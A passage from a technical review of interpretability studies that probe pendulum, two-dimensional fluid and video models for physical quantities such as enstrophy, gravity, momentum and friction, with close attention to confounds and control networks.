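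Bao also trained three networks on a pendulum with friction, where the correlations fell to between 0.02 and 0.09. This confirms that the search doesn't find constants where there are none. It doesn't show that those networks fail to encode energy, because the search would miss a decaying quantity even if the activations encoded it perfectly.

When the frictionless networks forecast 50 steps without seeing new frames, the energy-like quantity drifted. Adjusting the activations at every step to bring it back towards its starting value reduced the forecast error by 2.9%, 3.3% and 3.5% in the three networks. Doing the same with random polynomials usually increased the error, with a median increase of 54%. But in one network, 3 of 20 random polynomials did better than the energy-like one, and the best of them reduced the error by 21.9%. Bao fitted the energy-like polynomial and tested the correction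 on the same 52 clips, so the improvement might be smaller on new ones.

This test avoids two of the problems with the swap. It needs no new readout, and because it measures error, improvements for left and right swings can't cancel. But the nudge moves the activations in whatever direction changes the polynomial fastest, and that direction probably also affects the encoded angle and velocity. The forecasts could have improved because the nudge corrected the encoded speed, even if the network never uses energy.

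## Evidence from fluid flow

Modgil combined more of these controls than any of the pendulum and spring studies did. The networks learned from simulated two-dimensional flow. Most of their scores look good on their own, but not when compared with the scores of networks that could not have learned the law of motion.

### Energy, enstrophy and spectral shape

A two-dimensional flow has a velocity at every point. Its energy, E, is half the average squared velocity. Vorticity measures how fast the fluid spins around each point, and enstrophy, Z, is half the average squared vorticity. Viscosity, ν, is the fluid's internal friction.

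Any such flow is a sum of waves, and the energy spectrum E(k) says how much energy the waves of each wavenumber k carry. High wavenumbers correspond to small whirls. Boffetta and Ecke (2012), in *Two-Dimensional Turbulence*, give

E = ∫ E(k) dk

Z = ∫ k² E(k) dk

The ratio Z/E is therefore the average of k², weighted by energy. Modgil uses its logarithm, s = log(Z/E), as the measure of spectral shape, so

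log Z = log E + s

Doubling every velocity quadruples both energy and enstrophy and leaves s unchanged, so enstrophy normally rises with energy. Halving the size of the whirls at the same energy also quadruples the enstrophy. As with the spring, the target is a product of two quantities, and a probe for it can score well by tracking only one of them.

Elapsed time is a confound too. Without an outside force, energy and enstrophy change as

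dE/dt = −2νZ

dZ/dt = −2νP

where P, the palinstrophy, weights the spectrum by k⁴. Both can only fall. Spectral shape falls as well, because viscosity damps small whirls fastest. *Long time fate of two-dimensional incompressible high Reynolds number Navier-Stokes turbulence* (2022) notes that the ratio of enstrophy to energy never rises. With no viscosity, energy and enstrophy both stay constant.

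Modgil's sampling weakened the correlation between energy and enstrophy by scaling each starting flow to a root-mean-square vorticity between 2 and 4, which sets its enstrophy regardless of its shape. Its energy follows from log E = log Z − s, where E is energy, Z is enstrophy and s is spectral shape, so flows with small whirls start with less energy. In the data, log energy and spectral shape have a correlation of −0.82, and the sampling probably accounts for much of it. If the starting flows have the same correlation, energy explains only about a third of the variance in log enstrophy (1 − 0.82²).

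### A flow predictor and its controls

Modgil ran 2,000 simulations on a 64 × 64 grid. Half started from 2 to 12 vortices and half from random waves. A quarter of the runs had zero viscosity, and viscosity varied 17-fold across the rest. Each run went entirely into training, validation or testing, and 150 runs from a narrow band of Reynolds numbers, 286 to 389, formed a separate test set. Modgil fixed the hypotheses and pass marks before training any network and opened the test data once.

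The main network was a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It receives two consecutive frames and predicts the activations that a slowly updated copy of itself produces for a later frame, rather than the flow itself. Giving every frame the same activations would make this prediction trivial. To prevent that, Modgil added VICReg, a penalty that keeps each activation varying across frames and discourages activations from duplicating each other.

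The comparison networks have the same encoder architecture as the JEPA, which turns a frame into 128 activations. One is untrained, and another was trained on the invented dynamics described earlier. The static network was trained only to match altered copies of single frames, and the pixel predictor was trained to output the velocities of a later frame. The table gives the R² of linear probes, averaged over three copies of each network. Every row except viscosity includes Modgil's adjustment for elapsed time and type of starting flow.

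| Target | Untrained | JEPA | Invented dynamics | Static | Pixel predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log enstrophy | 0.727 | 0.930 | 0.956 | 0.973 | 0.890 |
| Log palinstrophy | 0.437 | 0.746 | 0.802 | 0.900 | 0.733 |
| Number of vortices (log) | 0.531 | 0.752 | 0.789 | 0.842 | 0.521 |
| Share of area dominated by rotation | 0.456 | 0.507 | 0.504 | 0.673 | 0.270 |
| Log rate of energy loss | 0.134 | 0.176 | 0.178 | 0.191 | 0.156 |
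| Log viscosity, from two frames | 0.481 | 0.457 | 0.522 | 0.699 | 0.710 |

The JEPA trained to predict the flow scored 0.930 for enstrophy. Training helped, since the untrained network scored 0.727. But the network trained on invented dynamics scored 0.956, and the static network, which never saw two frames in sequence, scored 0.973. Both leads over the JEPA are small but larger than the sampling of test runs can explain. These results weaken the usual interpretation of a score like 0.930, which is that predicting a flow teaches a network its physics.

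Both controls were trained on realistic images of flows, so they may well have learned what these flows look like, and that is apparently enough for a probe to recover enstrophy.

To pass Modgil's test for flow structure, a network had to show a clear gain over the untrained network on at least three of the first five targets, and one of the three had to be the share of area dominated by rotation. That share doesn't change when every velocity doubles, so a network can't improve its score just by encoding how strong the flow is. The JEPA failed because it made clear gains on enstrophy, palinstrophy and the number of vortices but not on the rotating share. Without the compulsory target, both the JEPA and the network trained on invented dynamics would have passed. The JEPA's gain on the number of vortices also fell below the threshold for a clear gain when Modgil averaged its activations over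 small shifts of the image.

Probably none of the networks could recover the rate of energy loss. It equals 2νZ, where ν is the viscosity and Z is the enstrophy, and a single frame doesn't directly show the viscosity. Given the ranges Modgil sampled, even a perfect reading of enstrophy would score only about 0.20 on the starting frames. We can therefore infer little about the networks from the low scores in that row.

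The held-out Reynolds band didn't separate the networks either. For every network and every target, errors there were between 0.71 and 1.46 times those in neighbouring bands. Like the gap in stiffness, the band lies inside the training range and is an easy test. Even the untrained network's errors stayed within these limits, so the result isn't evidence that any network learned physics.

### Flows with equal energy

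Modgil also looked for enstrophy without using labels, on the same principle as Bao's pendulum search. Using runs without viscosity, Modgil found the three directions in each network that varied least within a run compared with between runs. Modgil then reported the strongest correlation between any of these directions and the log of starting enstrophy. These flows have two steady quantities, energy and enstrophy, while the pendulum has only one, so a direction that seems to track enstrophy might be tracking energy instead.

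The untrained network shows how easily that could happen, because the direction that tracked energy at 0.948 was one of its steadiest. The input already determines the energy, as it does the pressure in the gas and star simulations of Internò and colleagues, and random weights are enough to expose it. Each unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum x of nearby velocities and passes it through a curved function, which for small x is roughly 0.5x + 0.4x². The first term averages to zero over the frame because the velocities do, but the squared term remains and grows with energy.

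The untrained network's steadiest directions also had a correlation of 0.514 with enstrophy, but energy alone could account for that. If energy explains a third of the variance in log enstrophy, the two have a correlation of about 0.57, so a direction with a correlation of 0.948 with energy should have a correlation of about 0.54 with enstrophy.

The JEPA scored 0.356 for enstrophy, while the pixel predictor scored 0.821. Modgil hadn't predicted this and followed it up on new data, so the follow-up was exploratory. One new set had 300 runs without viscosity that all started with the same energy, 0.2893. Energy stays constant in such runs, so a direction that encodes only energy would have the same value throughout the set.

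| Test set | Pixel predictor | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| General set, energies vary | 0.829 | 0.418 |
| Equal energies | 0.979 | 0.177 |

Modgil had committed to dropping the idea unless it held up on both datasets, and it did. The pixel predictor's direction did not simply track energy, while the untrained network lost most of its correlation when energy was constant.

When energy is constant, log enstrophy is s plus a constant. A direction that responded three times as strongly to energy as to shape would still track enstrophy perfectly on these flows, because only the shape part would vary. The rise from 0.829 to 0.979 therefore doesn't mean that the direction represents enstrophy more purely than the general set suggested. The equal-energy set rules out a direction that responds only to energy, but it can't distinguish enstrophy from spectral shape, or from a mixture of shape and energy.

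### Drawing the present frame is enough

Predicting further ahead made little difference to the pixel predictor's correlation with enstrophy, which stayed between 0.68 and 0.80 as the prediction went from 1 frame ahead to 32, although two of the four distances rest on only one or two networks. The pixel predictor's result had still looked like an effect of learning dynamics, because enstrophy is conserved when there is no viscosity and so might help a network predict the future. If that were the explanation, predicting further ahead should perhaps have made enstrophy more prominent.

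Modgil then trained autoencoders, which compress and redraw a frame without predicting anything. On the general set, autoencoders that redrew the present velocity or vorticity reached 0.82 and 0.81 respectively, about the same as the pixel predictor. Prediction therefore isn't needed to make enstrophy prominent. Modgil reports no autoencoder score on the equal-energy flows, so it is unclear whether autoencoders would also match the 0.979 there.

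A second preregistered study tested the autoencoders on 1,005 unseen runs, using networks trained from new random starting weights. The untrained network scored 0.380. The study also measured what happens when VICReg, the penalty used in the JEPA, is added to an autoencoder:

| What the autoencoder draws | Steadiest directions and enstrophy (correlation) | Same, with VICReg | Probe for log enstrophy (R²) | Same, with VICReg |
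|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | 0.860 | 0.522 | 0.862 | 0.933 |
| Vorticity | 0.799 | 0.650 | 0.806 | 0.955 |

The two plain autoencoders comfortably passed the preregistered test, which confirms this part of the finding. VICReg made enstrophy easier for a probe to read but harder to find among the steadiest directions. Modgil suggests VICReg's penalty keeps the information but spreads it across more of the activations. The penalty also made the drawings about 25 times less accurate, which could partly explain why enstrophy was harder to find among those directions.

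The drop for the vorticity autoencoder was 0.149, below the preregistered margin of 0.20. The networks from the exploratory stage had a drop of 0.262 on the same runs, which would have passed, so variation between networks was enough to change whether the test passed.

The field an autoencoder outputs also affects how strongly the enstrophy-tracking direction depends on energy. Modgil fitted this direction with log energy and spectral shape together. For autoencoders that output vorticity, the two coefficients were equal, as they are for enstrophy itself. For those that output the stream function, a smoother field whose slopes give the velocity, the energy coefficient was 3.13 times the shape coefficient. An equal-energy dataset would not reveal this kind of mixture.

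### Reading spectral shape without controlling it

Modgil also shifted the activations of 21 autoencoders and pixel predictors from the exploratory stage along chosen directions to see how the flow they generated changed. A direction fitted to predict spectral shape did so with a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99, but shifting activations along it barely changed the generated flow. The high correlation owed little to training, since an untrained encoder reached 0.96.

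The pixel predictor's enstrophy direction had almost as little effect. Shifting activations along it by two standard deviations either way changed the enstrophy of the predicted flow by only 1% to 5%, which in two of three networks was within the range for random directions. Liao and Cao got a similar result with a swap test on Poseidon-B, a pretrained fluid model. A probe for kinetic energy scored 0.92, but the swap had an effect of only 0.06 on the next frame.

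One possible reason is that the network holds another copy of the same information, as with the pendulum. Modgil's third study tested this by controlling which route each property could take through a redesigned autoencoder. The main pathway received every flow rescaled to the same strength, so overall strength, measured by log energy, could reach the drawing only through a separate code of eight numbers.

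To find the direction in the code that controls strength, Modgil chose the one whose effect came closest to multiplying the whole flow by a constant. Principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, are the usual choice, but here they mixed strength with shape because the two have a correlation of −0.82 in this data. If a code held only these two quantities, on equal scales, the first component would be an equal mixture of both and would carry 91% of the variance. In one exploratory design, Modgil's direction left under 4% of the change in the drawing unexplained, compared with 31% to 59% for the first principal component.

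The main pathway still carried spectral shape, so Modgil added noise to that pathway's copy of it. When a probe read shape from the pathway's input, its R² was 0.97 without noise and 0.61 with it. The code controlled shape only when the noise was present. The decoder apparently takes shape from whichever route is more reliable.

The final test used new networks and unseen flows, including another equal-energy set. A direction controlling strength appeared in all eight trained networks. A direction controlling shape appeared in three of the five networks with the noisy pathway and in none of the three without noise. Modgil had required it to appear in four of the five, so the preregistered verdict was "partially supported". With five networks, the true success rate could be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

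The decoder may therefore use spectral shape but read it from a better copy elsewhere, which would explain why the earlier pushes failed.

### Larger fluid models

All of Modgil's networks used small convolutional encoders of one type, and all the flows came from one simulator and one method of generating initial conditions. Modgil doesn't claim that the results carry over to larger networks or three-dimensional flow. The physics also differs in three dimensions, where vortex stretching can increase enstrophy, as Boffetta and Ecke explain.

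Studies of larger models or more varied fluids have mostly used fewer controls. In *Representation Learning for Spatiotemporal Physical Systems*, Qu, Morel and colleagues (2026) compared JEPAs with masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of a video. They froze both models and trained probes to estimate each fluid's physical parameters. For layers of fluid sliding past each other, the JEPA's mean squared error was 0.38 and the autoencoder's was 0.67. The JEPA also did better on the other two systems. The researchers conclude that predicting activations produces more physically informative representations than predicting pixels.

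Their main comparison includes neither an untrained network nor one trained on invented dynamics, so it is hard to tell how much of the JEPA's advantage comes from learning how fluids move. In Modgil's viscosity results, by contrast, the pixel predictor scored higher than the JEPA (0.710 versus 0.457). The two studies don't contradict each other, because their training tasks, probes and fluids all differ, but it is too early to conclude that one kind of training generally captures more physics.

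In *Sparse probes and murky physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) looked for enstrophy inside Walrus, a fluid model with 1.3 billion parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Within a single simulated run, they correlated each of 22,528 features with enstrophy over time. The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85, compared with a threshold of 0.30 that they got by shuffling the enstrophy values. But about 10% of the features passed that threshold, and they acknowledge that enstrophy doesn't distinguish between features very well.

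Elapsed time could explain many of those correlations. The flow's enstrophy falls throughout the run, so shuffling individual time steps makes the threshold too low, as it does for the damped spring. Exchanging whole series between runs would fix the threshold, but Rosenfeld and Sonnewald would need to compare many runs, ideally with the same starting energy, to separate enstrophy from energy as well.

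## Evidence from video models

A video model receives only pixels, so a probe for speed, mass or gravity may be detecting some property of the image instead. Studies give good evidence that video models encode the direction of motion and that two video generators encode gravity. The evidence for speed, momentum, mass and friction is weaker, often because every clip has the same length and camera.

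### Confounds that a camera adds

In clips of fixed length, speed determines distance. A ball moving at 3 metres per second covers 6 metres in every two-second clip, so a probe that reads distance scores as well as one that reads speed. A faster ball also changes more of the picture from one frame to the next. Varying clip length separates speed from distance, and varying the ball's size helps separate speed from the amount of change between frames.

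Apparent size can be a proxy for distance or mass. A ball looks the same on film as one twice as large, twice as far away and moving twice as fast, unless something else in the scene shows the scale. If both balls are made of the same material, the larger one has eight times the mass. Fixing the camera's distance removes the ambiguity, but a probe can then predict mass from apparent size.

Gravity can similarly be confounded with peak height and flight time. A ball launched upwards at speed v peaks after a time v/g, at a height of v²/2g, and returns to its starting height after 2v/g. If every ball has the same launch speed, a probe can predict gravity from the peak height or the flight time without any information about acceleration.

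### Speed and direction of a moving ball

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) probed two kinds of video network, a JEPA called V-JEPA 2 and a masked autoencoder called VideoMAE-v2. The team rendered 392 clips of a single ball seen from above, with eight directions, seven speeds from 1 to 7 metres per second, and seven random starting points for each combination of direction and speed. Linear probes could read speed from the earliest layers, but direction only from about a third of the way through the network.

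The grid makes speed and direction independent. But every clip has 16 frames and every ball has the same size and mass, so speed is proportional to both distance travelled and momentum. The data therefore can't show which of these three quantities a layer encodes.

Image change could also explain why speed appears so early. The ball is 60 cm wide and moves between 4 and 29 cm from one frame to the next. Over that range, the area of the image that changes is almost proportional to speed. V-JEPA 2 processes frames in pairs, so its first layers can easily compute the difference between two frames. A ball moving left changes as much of the image as one moving right, so the changed area depends on speed but not direction. Joseph and colleagues report no probes for these quantities on raw pixels or an untrained network, either of which would have helped test this explanation.

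The acceleration result has a more serious problem. The team could decode acceleration as early in the networks as velocity, and concluded that the networks don't need to compute velocity first. But in all 280 acceleration clips, the ball starts from rest and accelerates steadily, so its average speed, final speed and distance travelled are all proportional to its acceleration. A probe for acceleration could be using any of these quantities instead, so the clips can't show whether the networks compute velocity first. Adding clips in which the ball starts fast and slows down would separate acceleration from the other quantities.

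The evidence for direction is stronger. Direction is also confounded with position, since balls that move right tend to end up on the right. But with these starting points and speeds, a linear probe that reads only the ball's average position would score about 0.34 for direction, and one that reads only its final position would score about 0.60. The team's probe reached 0.97. Probes trained on one half of the frame also began to work on the other half about a third of the way through the model's layers, which probes that relied on position could not do.

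Suppressing attention between nearby patches in those layers cut the R² for direction from 0.97 to 0.14, while accuracy at classifying still images fell only from 33.7% to 33.1%. In CLEVRER, a dataset of simulated scenes with several objects, direction emerged at a similar depth, but R² for velocity was only about 0.2 when averaged over objects of the same shape.

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that, for balls launched on parabolic paths, linear probes on three video generators recovered the launch position with an R² of at least 0.99 and the launch velocity with an R² of 0.88 to 0.99. These scores don't establish that the generators compute velocity, because a linear probe can derive it by subtracting the ball's starting position from a later one if a layer encodes both.

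Researchers have also probed for whether a video is physically possible. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, used pairs of similar videos, one possible and one impossible. These pairs work like matched sets because most static cues are the same in both videos. Linear probes got both videos right in 36% to 50% of pairs, compared with 83% to 95% for probes that could combine information across frames. Those stronger probes may have computed part of the answer themselves instead of only reading it from the video model.

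### Gravity and momentum in video generators

Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) studied the video generators Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0 in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* They simulated 200 videos each of a rolling ball, two colliding balls and a ball in flight. They added noise to each video, ran the generator on it once, and averaged the activations over the patches covering the object, about 1% to 2% of all patches. They used linear probes and put each video entirely in either the training set or the test set.

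Their sampling removes some confounds. Gravity ranges from 0.14 to 0.26 m/s², independently of launch velocity, and the ball never lands during the clip, so gravity can't be inferred from flight time. Peak height accounts for only about 22% of the variance in log gravity. But the ball's change in height between the first and last frames accounts for 53% of the variance in gravity.

Every ball has the same density, so mass varies only with size. Kneifl and colleagues chose this because a video can't otherwise reveal absolute mass. Their probes for mass are therefore also probes for size. In the rolling videos, size and speed vary independently, so speed alone doesn't determine momentum. But as with stiffness and amplitude, a linear probe can still approximate momentum fairly well by adding separate readings of size and speed.

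The table compares their scores, with signal and noise at equal strength, with what simpler readings would score given the ranges they sampled.

| Target | Wan | CogVideoX | Open-Sora | Simpler reading | Its R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.61 | Change in height | 0.53 |
| Launch angle | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.83 | Horizontal distance | about 0.8 |
| Momentum, rolling ball | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.85 | Radius and speed, added | 0.90 |
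| Kinetic energy, rolling ball | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.78 | Radius and speed, added | 0.84 |
| Total momentum, two balls | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.58 | Velocities, ignoring mass | about 0.7 |

For gravity, Wan and CogVideoX score far above what the simpler reading would give, while Open-Sora scores only slightly above it. The momentum and energy scores are about what a probe would get from size and speed separately, so they are little evidence that the generators compute momentum or energy. Total momentum is a partial exception, because a probe that used the whole frame instead of the patches on the balls scored 0.82 for Wan and 0.90 for CogVideoX. Those scores are hard to explain without some information about mass.

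Kneifl and colleagues acknowledge some of this overlap. In their data, momentum and kinetic energy have a correlation of 0.85 with each other, and correlations of 0.71 and 0.73, respectively, with total mass.

They also fitted the same kind of probe to the generator's input, the noisy video in compressed form and a clean first frame. Even at the lowest noise level, the probes on the activations beat this baseline by 0.40 to 0.69 for gravity and launch angle. The comparison favours the generators because averaging the input over the object largely discards the object's position. Gravity could be calculated exactly from the object's heights at three evenly spaced moments.

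A test on single frames is more convincing. Probes given the generators' activations from only one time position scored 0.41 to 0.81 for gravity, while probes given the noise-free compressed video at the same position scored 0.07 to 0.12. The generators must therefore have combined information from several frames.

In another control, probes trained on labels shuffled between videos had an average R² of −0.056, so the scores from correct labels don't come from fitting noise. The team also probed patches away from the object. Those that mirrored the object's movement on the opposite side of the frame kept some information about direction, but fixed patches of the same size had much less. This ties the information to the object's location, though size and distance travelled are also properties of the object.

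In the collision videos, the speeds before and after impact have a correlation of only 0.22, so one explains about 5% of the variance in the other. Probes could still decode the later speed from activations for the earlier frames, with 80% of the usual score in Wan, 57% in CogVideoX and 51% in Open-Sora. The correlation between the speeds can't account for these scores, but the scores aren't evidence that the generators predicted the collision, because each patch can draw on the whole clip, including the frames after impact.

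### Moving the probes to new scenes

Kneifl and colleagues then tested the probes on scenes that differed in one respect from the training videos. Without adjustment, the median R² was 0.16, and 26 of 57 scores were negative. The predictions still had a median correlation of 0.896 with the true values, so most of the error came from a wrong scale or offset. After they corrected both using ten videos from each new scene, the median scores were:

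| Change | Wan | CogVideoX | Open-Sora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard floor instead of wood | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Can instead of ball | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Five balls instead of two | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Camera at an angle instead of overhead | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The first three changes show that the Wan and CogVideoX probes don't depend much on the scene's appearance. These changes don't test whether a speed probe relies on the distance travelled, because a faster object still travels further on a checkerboard floor.

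The angled camera changes how speed relates to distance on the screen, because an object moving towards or away from it covers fewer pixels than one moving across its view. The transferred speed probes scored 0.54 for Wan and 0.47 for CogVideoX, while new probes fitted to the angled videos scored 0.91 and 0.92. This would be expected if the original probes were reading movement across the image, although the unfamiliar view could have affected them in other ways.

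All the cans have the same radius, so if their density and length are also fixed, momentum is proportional to speed. New probes fitted to the can videos have the same scores for momentum and speed in all three generators, which is consistent with this. A momentum probe could therefore transfer to the cans by tracking only speed.

The team also changed the direction a generated ball rolled. In 52 cases where the ball would have rolled left, they pushed the activations along a probe's direction for "right". The ball then rolled right in 45% of cases for Wan, 35% for CogVideoX and 31% for Open-Sora. Asking for a ball that rolls right in the prompt worked in 30%, 2% and 4% of cases, respectively. Pushing towards the left never made a ball roll right, but it often disrupted the motion so much that the ball no longer clearly rolled left either. They couldn't steer other quantities this way, so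 whether the generators use gravity or momentum remains untested.

### Mass and friction when appearance gives no clue

Mehta and Baviskar (2026) separated mass from size in *CALIPER* by simulating 2,000 boxes whose mass and friction varied independently of their size, shape and colour. A puck of fixed mass hit each box twice at known speeds, and the video showed how far the box slid. A third clip stopped at the moment of impact, and a linear model had to use a frozen network's activations to predict how far the box would slide.

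With a fixed camera and an empty table, V-JEPA 2 scored 0.995, raw pixels 0.996 and an untrained network 0.977. Predictions from the puck's speed alone scored 0.524. Swapping in the first two clips of a different box brought the scores back to about that level, so the predictions did depend on what happened to each box. But a fixed camera makes sliding distance so easy to read that training adds almost nothing. The videos by Joseph and colleagues, with one ball and a fixed overhead camera, are similar enough that raw pixels might do well there too.

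The researchers then changed the camera position, lighting, floor colour and background objects in every clip. V-JEPA 2 still scored 0.974, while VideoMAE scored 0.912, raw pixels 0.861 and the untrained network 0.476. Networks that process one frame at a time scored about 0.7. V-JEPA 2 has a modest advantage, because a simple baseline that uses the differences between low-resolution frames scored 0.944.

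Even a perfect prediction wouldn't show that a network had worked out mass and friction separately. The box leaves the collision at a speed u, which is proportional to the puck's speed and depends on the box's mass. It then slides

distance = u² / (2μg)

where μ is the friction coefficient. A heavy box on a slippery surface can therefore slide as far as a light box on a rough one, at every puck speed. To predict the third slide, a network needs only the distance from an earlier one and the two puck speeds.

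Separating mass from friction requires more detail, such as how quickly the box slows down. In the fixed-camera scene, linear probes on V-JEPA 2 scored 0.965 for mass and 0.904 for friction, but probes on raw pixels scored higher, at 0.983 and 0.940. The untrained network's friction score rose from 0.361 to 0.672 when Mehta and Baviskar concatenated its activations across frames instead of averaging them. Its predictions of the slide didn't improve, so the way activations are combined can by itself change how networks rank by probe score.

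They also removed the information about mass that a linear probe could find, then refitted the prediction. For raw pixels, the prediction worsened by 0.001 with the fixed camera and by 0.350 with the varied scenes. With a fixed camera, many pixels carry the same information about the slide, so removing one copy has little effect on the prediction.

Scores were much lower for the identical-looking objects in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*. On short clips of pushes, a small network trained only on video had an R² of 0.13 for mass, 0.07 for drag and −0.03 for stiffness. Giving the network touch measurements as an extra input left the stiffness score at −0.01, but training it to predict touch raised the score to 0.43, even when touch wasn't an input. Stiffness barely changes how an object moves, so encoding it would do little to help a network predict future images.

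### Elasticity and friction in real videos

In *Inferring Dynamic Physical Properties from Video Foundation Models*, Zhan, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained small nonlinear readouts on V-JEPA 2 and on a video generator, DynamiCrafter, to predict the elasticity of a bouncing ball, the viscosity of a poured liquid and the friction on a sliding block. They used 10,000 simulated training videos for each property and reported correlations between the predicted and true values. Objects were the same size in every simulated video.

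| Property | Network | Similar simulated videos | New camera angles and other settings | Real videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity | V-JEPA 2 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Elasticity | DynamiCrafter | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Viscosity | V-JEPA 2 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Viscosity | DynamiCrafter | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Friction | V-JEPA 2 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Friction | DynamiCrafter | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.25 |

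The results in the first column may depend heavily on simple distances. Bounce height equals drop height times the square of elasticity, and the training videos used drops of only 0.25 to 0.4 metres. If elasticity ranged evenly from 0.5 to 1, bounce height alone would explain about 90% of the variance in log elasticity. The second test used higher drops, 0.4 to 0.5 metres, so a readout based on bounce height alone would overestimate elasticity, but this error would not show up in the correlation.

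Friction is just as easily confounded. The block's starting speed varied from 0.6 to 1 metre per second and the friction coefficient from 0 to 0.2. If every block slid until it stopped, the distance it slid would alone explain about 92% of the variance in log friction. The scores fell sharply on real videos. Training the readouts on some real videos, with different objects and surfaces from those in the test, raised the scores to 0.73 for V-JEPA 2 and 0.80 for DynamiCrafter.

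Matching the stopping distances would give a stricter test. A block that starts at 0.6 metres per second with a friction coefficient of 0.05 slides about 37 cm, and so does one that starts at 1.2 metres per second with a coefficient of 0.2. The first takes 1.2 seconds to stop and the second 0.6, so a readout has to distinguish them by how quickly they slow down.
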